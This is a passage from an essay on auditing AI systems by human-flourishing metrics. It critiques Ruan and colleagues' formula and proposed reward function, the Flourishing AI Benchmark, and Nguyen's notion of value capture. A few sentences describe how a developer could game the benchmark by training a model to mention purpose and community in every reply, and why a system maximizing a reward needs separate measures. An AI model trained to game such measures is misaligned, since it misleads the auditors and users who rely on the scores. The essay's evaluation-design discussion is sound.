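These conditions resemble the floors in the previous section, and they protect people better than the ratio does. Suppose one project raises a town's flourishing by 2 points for £1 million and another raises it by 10 points for £10 million. The small project has twice the return per pound, but a town that can afford either may well prefer the large one, and the last condition gives it a chance to say so.

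The full formula given by Ruan and colleagues, (*F*ₜ₊₁ − *F*ₜ) / *C*ₜ, has a more serious fault. It compares flourishing after the system arrived with flourishing before. If a town's score rises from 60 to 62 but would have reached 63 without the system, the formula credits the system with a two-point gain when it left the town one point worse off. In the text of their paper, Ruan and colleagues call for a comparison with an explicit counterfactual, and auditors should use that comparison instead.

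The plan is also weak on independence. Ruan and colleagues want companies already adopting AI to run the first trials. They say the company shouldn't set the thresholds alone, and they call for independent validation, but a company that has spent millions on a system has an interest in the result. The Gujarat reform suggests having someone other than the company pick the evaluator, pay the fee and repeat some of the interviews.

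Ruan and colleagues also propose putting flourishing into the objectives of AI systems themselves, with the formula

*R* = *αΠ* + *βF*.

*Π* is profit, output or a similar measure, and *α* and *β* are weights. As AI makes goods abundant, *β* would approach 1 and flourishing would become the main goal. The paper states that its framework is not a "ready-made universal reward function", since nobody has calibrated the weights or tried it in the field. Anyone auditing a system that maximizes *R* would need a second set of measures that is not part of the reward.

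### Scoring answers instead of lives

Hilliard and colleagues introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark in 2025. It gives results in less than a year by scoring an AI model's written answers to questions related to seven parts of a good life, including relationships, health, character and faith. Like the Human Development Index, it combines the scores with a geometric mean. Ruan and colleagues report that the 28 models tested in the first round scored lowest on faith, character and meaning.

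A developer can run such a test before releasing a model and compare versions within hours. But the benchmark scores only the quality of answers, which can differ from their effect on users' lives. Suppose a chatbot gives a lonely man good advice, to make friends by joining a choir, but he enjoys the conversation so much that he returns to it every evening, never joins, and stays lonely. A bad answer can also help someone, for example by frustrating them enough that they phone their sister instead. Only a study that follows people over time, with a comparison group, could show whether models with higher scores leave their users better off.

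A developer could also easily game the benchmark by training a model on thousands of similar questions until it mentions purpose and community in every reply. For these reasons, a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that gives cruel or reckless advice in a test will probably give some to its users, but excellent advice in a test doesn't show that the model will help them.

### When people adopt the metric

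A progress metric can also change the values of the people whose lives it measures. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over. For example, a woman might buy a fitness tracker because she wants to feel well, but a year later mostly want to reach 10,000 steps a day, even if that means walking on an injured ankle.

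Unlike gaming, which changes only the number, value capture changes what people want. The woman with the tracker sincerely wants more steps, so if an auditor asked whether the device was giving her what she wanted, she would say yes.

Nguyen's main objection is that standardized metrics fit individual lives poorly. A large institution needs numbers that mean the same thing everywhere, so it leaves out whatever varies from case to case. People can usually adjust their values as they learn what suits their own lives, but they can't adjust a number that someone else has defined for millions of users. The woman could decide that swimming does her more good than walking, but her tracker would still count steps.

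Auditors rely on people to notice what a metric leaves out, so they should worry that a widely used metric can change what people notice. Suppose a government publishes a monthly flourishing score for every town, and AI assistants mention it whenever they give advice about where to live or how to vote. Even if no system is maximizing the score, after ten years residents may judge a plan to close the library by its effect on the score. If the score doesn't include reading, few of them will object. The auditor will then find that public opinion and the metric agree, and may take this as evidence that the metric is sound.

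No one knows how often this happens to whole populations, and a metric's influence can also be good. Publishing loneliness figures may lead a government to care about something it used to ignore, and a runner who trains for a faster time may get fitter and enjoy it. The danger is greatest when one number is used everywhere and people no longer hear other accounts of a good life.

To guard against value capture, auditors can ask people what has got better or worse in their lives before showing them any score or list of categories, and can let each town add its own indicators. They can also keep some criteria secret, which helps protect the criteria from gaming by developers too. Citizens might reasonably object to secret standards for judging how their society is doing, but an auditor could publish the secret criteria after each audit and use different ones next time.
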